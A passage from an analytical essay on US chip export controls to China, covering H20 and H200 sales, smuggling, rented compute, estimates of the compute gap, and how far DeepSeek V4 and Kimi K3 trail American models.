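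The first part of this is plausible for an ordinary customer. But Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* points out that China is trying to end exactly this kind of dependence. Its government soon showed this when its internet regulator summoned Nvidia at the end of July over fears that H20s could be tracked (Tang, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*, 2025). In August, Tencent said it had enough chips and no plans to buy H20s, according to ETO's *NVIDIA's H20s under scrutiny* (2025).

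Beijing discouraged companies from buying the H20, which is awkward for Wildeford's side too, because it suggests China may not have badly needed the chip. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* notes that some experts suspected a negotiating tactic to get better chips. If that was the aim, China succeeded in getting them.

### The H200

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25 percent going to the US government. The deal excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20 and, unlike the H20, is strong for training. Mowshowitz collected reactions, including several from Wildeford, in *Selling H200s to China Is Unwise and Unpopular*.

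Trump had promised conditions to protect national security. Wildeford wondered what they would be, adding: "Seems important!" He also endorsed a critique by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations. In Wildeford's summary, the sale would give China chips about two years ahead of what it could make, without doing much to slow its own chip development. In large quantities, these chips would be enough for China to compete with American AI and cloud companies. The United States had "a huge compute advantage", he wrote, and the sale "gives a lot of that away".

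His objection depends on quantity, as did most of the expert analysis. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that a Chinese supercomputer built from H200s would cost about 50 percent more than an American one built from Blackwells for the same training work, and between two and six times as much for inference. China could bear those extra costs because it has plentiful electricity and a government willing to pay. Semafor's *With chip exports, the US-China AI race will go global* predicted that China would remain behind in the huge clusters used for training but would be able to sell inference to the rest of the world.

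Mowshowitz thought there was essentially no good argument for selling H200s to China, partly because every H200 made for China uses factory capacity that could have served an American customer. One of his readers raised an argument he had left out. The reader argued that trade gives both countries a reason to stay at peace, and that an embargo can push a rival towards war, as the American embargo on Japan did before Pearl Harbor. Wildeford's points about compute do not address the risk of war.

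The formal terms followed on 13 January 2026. Officials would now review applications case by case instead of presuming denial. The rule also capped exports of each chip to China at half the volume sold to American customers. The cap partly addresses Wildeford's objection about quantity, though half of American sales could still be many chips.

### Smuggling and rented chips

On the day of Trump's announcement, the Justice Department publicised a case against a network that had tried to send $160 million worth of H100s and H200s to China. Prosecutors described the chips as among the most advanced ever developed. "Wow - this DOJ really gets it," Wildeford wrote. "Trump should listen."

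The case was a small part of the smuggling. Tom's Hardware put the total at a billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips in three months of 2025. Nvidia's sales to Singapore grew from $2.3 billion to $23.7 billion in two years, which Hausenloy took as a sign that buyers there were passing chips on to China. That is weaker evidence, since Nvidia's sales were growing fast almost everywhere. In *AI American Dream*, Feith warned Congress in 2026 that smuggling and loopholes might have let vast quantities of chips through.

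People do not pay smugglers for things they can easily do without, so smuggling does not prove that the controls have failed, as critics claim. Peter compares the controls to the sanctions on Russian oil, which are widely evaded but still forced Russia to sell at $15 to $20 a barrel below the world price. The amount smuggled also matters. At $30,000 a chip, a billion dollars buys about 33,000 chips, which would transform a lab of DeepSeek's size but is a small fraction of the million that OpenAI could order.

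Renting was a bigger gap, and it was legal, because a Chinese company could use Nvidia chips in a data centre abroad without importing any. David had predicted in the forum thread that companies would get around the embargo by leasing through proxies. Grunewald replied that leasing gave the US government leverage, because it could cut off most of the world's rentable supply whenever it chose. In June 2026 the government issued an emergency fix for a related loophole involving overseas subsidiaries, which ChinaTalk discussed with McGuire.

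A broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026, requiring licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*, November 2026). The Chinese lab Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to this computing power entirely, according to unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026).

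If that estimate is right, it supports Wildeford's view that chips still limit what Chinese labs can do. It also means that for three years after the 2023 rules, at least one leading lab did much of its work on hardware that the controls were meant to deny it. Chinese models from that period are therefore fairly good evidence that the controls often failed to restrict access to hardware, which makes them a poor guide to what a lab can achieve when the controls are effective.

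## The compute gap and the US lead

At the start of June 2025, just after DeepSeek released R1-0528, an updated R1, Wildeford wrote, "Latest DeepSeek 4-11 months behind US". Mowshowitz (2025) reproduces the post in *DeepSeek-r1-0528 Did Not Have a Moment*. The writer Gwern's *‘DeepSeek’ directory* lists a Wildeford post dated 2 June alongside R1-0528, almost certainly the same one.

Wildeford has been less exact about compute. In December 2025 he called the American advantage "huge", and the factor of ten in the forum comment was an illustration. Grunewald made the stronger claim, in Wildeford's newsletter, that compute still decides who wins the AI race. Wildeford's defence of the controls depends on some version of that claim, because if more compute does not keep American models ahead, one of the main reasons for protecting the advantage disappears.

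### How large the compute gap is

The size of the compute gap depends on how powerful each side's chips are, how many it has, and how much computing power it gets from abroad. Estimates that cover only one of these differ widely.

Feith told Congress in 2026 that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could widen to 17 times by 2027. The 2027 figure assumes that both companies meet their published roadmaps. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950PR, still lagged the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. Huawei can link many weaker chips into one large machine, but then it needs more chips.

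Nvidia's Jensen Huang has described a much smaller gap. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) quote him as saying "China is right behind us". They agreed that Chinese hardware was catching up in calculation and data transfer, but thought major bottlenecks remained. Huang later said China was "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking, and McGuire disputed this in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. In *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire argued that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia and that the export controls should therefore stay. Huang's case for selling to China is easier to make if China has nearly caught up.

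The difference in output is larger still. Huawei plans to ship 750,000 of its 950PR chips in 2026, according to a Reuters figure in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026). ChinaTalk equates that to one week of American chip production, adjusted for quality, which would make the ratio about 50 to one over a year. The comparison sets a single Huawei product against everything American companies make, and it leaves out the foreign chips that Chinese labs use. It is a fair guide to how little Huawei could replace in 2026 but greatly exaggerates the gap in what labs can train on.

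Smuggling alone makes a large difference to the compute gap. In *No Red Flags*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At one to two kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, that is roughly 750,000 to 1.5 million chips.

Part of their evidence is public trade data. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears in China's imports from Taiwan but not in Taiwan's exports to China. China reports importing 75 times more server value from Taiwan than Taiwan reports shipping there. Legal sales of ordinary servers account for some of the difference, but the shipments through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, which suggests AI hardware. The authors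 count at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026. Their 1.5-gigawatt total also depends on private sources, so outsiders cannot check it the same way.

The most useful estimate for judging Chinese labs is probably Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026. It divides the compute installed in the United States by the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. It then projects this ratio under two American policies. In one, Washington lets Chinese firms rent American compute through the big US cloud companies; in the other, it enforces the limits on renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

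| US policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip output grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised renting | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

If the American total is the same in both cases, strict enforcement would leave Chinese firms with about 40 percent less compute in 2027 than they would otherwise have. By 2030, Chinese chip production matters at least as much as American policy. Strict enforcement with fast growth in Chinese production leaves the same fivefold gap as supervised renting with slow growth. Rhodium Group considers a muddle between the two policies most likely.

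National totals also don't show how compute is divided among companies. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times more on compute than MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI outspent them by even more. Chinese labs would have less compute even without export controls, because they have less money. ChinaTalk reports that Gulf investors have put about $100 million into MiniMax and Zhipu, compared with about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI. Export controls can explain only the part of the gap that Chinese companies could have afforded to close.

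### Measuring a lead in months

An analyst can turn benchmark scores into a gap in months by finding the first American model that scored as well as a given Chinese model and counting the time between their releases. Wildeford's range of 4 to 11 months came from doing this with three benchmarks that Epoch AI had run on R1-0528.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, R1-0528 scored 76 percent. Wildeford put it about five months behind American models, which implies that one of them reached that level around the end of 2024. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on real software engineering problems, R1-0528 scored 33 percent and was about 11 months behind. That points to June 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The gap was shortest, at about four months, on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, where R1-0528 scored 97 percent and OpenAI's o3 scored 98.

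The MATH result deserves the least weight. The best models get nearly everything right on it, so the measured lead shrinks whether or not the real one does. Wildeford said this should be the last time anyone used the benchmark, and he called for more good tests of the gap between the US and China. The long lag on software tasks is more worrying for DeepSeek because they resemble paid work. But Epoch AI ran them with a standard set of tools, and R1-0528 often submitted its fixes without checking them properly. One developer got much better behaviour from it with more elaborate instructions.

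The estimated gap also depends on who runs the test. DeepSeek reported a score of 81 percent on GPQA Diamond, while Epoch AI measured 76 percent. American models reached 76 percent before they reached 81 percent, so using DeepSeek's figure gives a shorter gap. Developers also choose which benchmark results to publish.

Timing also distorts estimates of the gap. A Chinese lab appears to fall one day further behind every day until it releases something, then suddenly catch up, so the gap looks smallest when measured on release day. This may explain part of the disagreement over DeepSeek in 2025. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress testified that DeepSeek's best work was about eight months behind, while Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) put China's models three to six months behind in May.

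The US lead is longer if we count models that American companies have built but not made available to the public. These models clearly belong in a comparison of which country is ahead in building AI, even though outsiders often cannot test them. Leaving them out makes sense for a customer choosing between products.

### DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026. In its technical paper, the company admitted that the strongest version fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and suggested that DeepSeek trailed the frontier "by approximately 3 to 6 months", in a passage that Willison quotes. It considered V4 comparable to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* concluded that V4 gave no evidence that the gap was shrinking, which fitted existing estimates of about seven months.

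Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, put V4 Pro about eight months behind. That goes back to August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. CAISI's estimate and DeepSeek's therefore differ by only a few months. The choice of tests can easily produce a difference of that size, and DeepSeek has earned some trust by volunteering that it is behind.

V4 is fairly good evidence that a shortage of compute slows a lab. DeepSeek warned customers that it could serve only a limited number of V4 Pro users because it lacked high-end chips, and said prices should fall once Huawei shipped its new systems in volume. According to the Chinese outlet 36Kr, whose reporting ChinaTalk translated, DeepSeek also put off training V4 to generate images because it was short of compute and cash.

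V4's delay came partly from a shortage of chips and partly from bad luck, politics and the founder's reluctance to build a business. According to the same reporting, DeepSeek had a serious training failure in mid-2025 while adapting its software to different chips, and the move from Nvidia to Huawei helped delay V4. ChinaTalk thinks DeepSeek lost money and talent because of political pressure to prove that Chinese chips could do the job, while its competitors relied on smuggled chips and rented Nvidia hardware. It also thinks DeepSeek still trained V4 on Nvidia chips in the end. DeepSeek had also lost important researchers to Tencent, ByteDance and others. Three months later, a lab with the same chips and fewer of these problems did better.

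### Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot, a start-up with roughly 300 employees, announced Kimi K3. The model had 2.8 trillion parameters, which made it almost twice the size of V4 and the largest open-weight model so far. A week earlier, SemiAnalysis had written that Chinese labs were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* contrasted that claim with the new model.

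The reaction resembled that of January 2025. Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Shen, in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reported that the gap was down to "a matter of weeks". Moonshot, however, said in its own announcement that K3 still trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

Moonshot's published results show how easily a list of benchmarks can mislead. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) counted 35 benchmarks in those results. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. By that count K3 was ahead of Sol, but Moonshot itself did not believe it was. Moonshot had also run every test with K3 at maximum effort, which uses far more computation than most customers would pay for.

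Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, attributes the Axios headline to Arena, which ranks models by user votes and had also overrated R1. He guessed that K3 was at least four months behind, and most likely six. A preliminary score on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, also implied a gap of about six months. That score was exactly on the trend line of earlier Chinese models, so K3 was roughly as good as expected. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* is more favorable, and estimates that the gap had fallen from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five.

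Other estimates were narrower. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt compared only the quality of pre-training and put K3 about eight months behind. A joint American and British assessment found it about six months behind in cyber ability. Mowshowitz also judged K3 clearly weaker than Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April but not released to the public. K3 had not matched a model already more than three months old, so the gap had to be longer than that, though a comparison limited to public models would miss this evidence.

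Nearly all estimates of the US lead fall between three and eight months. The US was still ahead in July, but its lead had probably narrowed. Britain's AI Security Institute had also found the gap narrowing before K3 came out. On narrow cyber tasks, open-weight models trailed by four to seven months, down from six to ten months the year before. On a long simulated attack, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, while V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Longer tasks are probably a better measure of the risk of real attacks.

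A gap of fewer months doesn't necessarily mean a smaller difference in ability, because AI was improving faster in 2026 than in 2025. Mowshowitz thought the shorter gap in cyber capabilities represented about as much progress as the longer gap had a year earlier.

### Distillation and K3's chips

Anthropic had accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of copying its models through industrial-scale distillation. It counted more than 16 million conversations from over 24,000 fake accounts, according to the entry in Gwern's directory. Distillation saves a lab much of the work of learning what good answers look like, but the lab first needs access to the stronger model.

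Several clues suggest that K3 learned from Claude. In one user's tests, K3 identified itself as Claude about one time in ten, and others noticed that its reasoning resembled Claude's. However, the internet contains a lot of text written by Claude, and a model can pick up some of Claude's manner from it. One security tester also found K3 strangely weak at cyber tasks. This may be another clue, because Claude Fable refuses many of those tasks and Moonshot would have had few answers to copy.

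It is harder to say how much distillation helped. The researcher Gavin Leech guessed that it explained 15 percent of K3's unusually large benchmark gains and that tuning for the benchmarks explained more. Ball had joined OpenAI, a competitor, by then and had little reason to be generous, but he thought distillation could not explain away K3's performance. He found it about level with the best public models of early 2026 in coding.

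K3 is just as good for customers whether or not Moonshot used distillation to make it, but a lab that depends on distillation cannot use it to overtake the model it copies. Mowshowitz drew the same distinction a year earlier when discussing R1-0528. He thought DeepSeek might be releasing models four to eight months behind the frontier while remaining more than 12 months behind in its ability to advance it.

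The dispute over K3's chips followed similar lines. Axios pointed to the smuggling networks that supply Chinese companies, but this is evidence about the industry rather than K3. More specifically, Moonshot reportedly depends on Nvidia chips rented abroad. If it trained K3 on those, K3 is weak evidence of what a lab can do without American hardware. The Trump administration responded to K3's release with new threats, which DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) linked to accusations of intellectual property theft.

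Moonshot soon ran short of chips to serve its customers. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that the company stopped taking new subscriptions within three days. But because K3 is open-weight, other companies can run it on their own machines. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that American chips and cloud services help Chinese models spread this way. A chip shortage in China therefore limits Moonshot's revenue more than it limits the use of K3.

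### Whether compute sustains the lead

Anthropic argues in a policy paper on AI leadership in 2028 that compute is America's main advantage and that loopholes have let Chinese labs stay close. On this view, tighter controls would lengthen the lead. Chatham House has concluded nearly the opposite, that labs adapt to hardware limits instead of being held back by them. K3 is the best evidence so far for that view, since the gap narrowed while American companies were spending far more.

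A rough calculation shows why a large compute gap can produce only a short lead. Amodei guesses that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls fourfold each year. At that rate, a lab that arrives six months late needs half the leader's compute, and one that arrives nine months late needs a little over a third. The later lab can also skip many failed experiments, because the leader's product shows what works, and distillation reduces the compute it needs further. A country with a sixth of the compute can stay this close behind if one or two labs concentrate on a single large run.

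RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued before V4 or K3 existed that export controls affect a whole industry more than any single training run, so China can produce competitive models and still lack the compute to run AI widely. This makes K3 weaker evidence that the controls have failed. It also makes model comparisons a poor way to defend the controls, because the main effects would appear in how many experiments a lab can try and how many users it can serve.

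The steady lag of several months may not be due to a lack of chips, since a lab that waits to see what works will trail the leader even if it has all the chips it wants. Mowshowitz thinks that China has chosen to follow quickly, and that trying to lead would be difficult and expensive even if American labs paused. If he is right, some of the lead that defenders credit to compute comes from China's strategy. There is better, more direct evidence that compute limits Chinese labs, such as V4's limited service, Moonshot's closed subscriptions and the longer wait between releases that Moonshot expects without rented chips.

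By late 2026, events had shifted in favour of those who stress compute. *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) describes how Washington and the American labs acted against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation within one month. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) forecasts a possible gap of up to nine months, but K3's results in July remain the stronger evidence of what Chinese labs had achieved.

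Even a nine-month gap would be hard to interpret, because the crackdown restricts both chips and copying. If Chinese models fall behind, defenders of the controls can attribute it to the lack of compute, and people who see China as a fast follower can attribute it to the loss of access to Claude. The evidence will also take time to arrive. Grunewald estimates that a model takes 6 to 18 months to develop, so the November restrictions on rented chips should affect models released between about May 2027 and May 2028.
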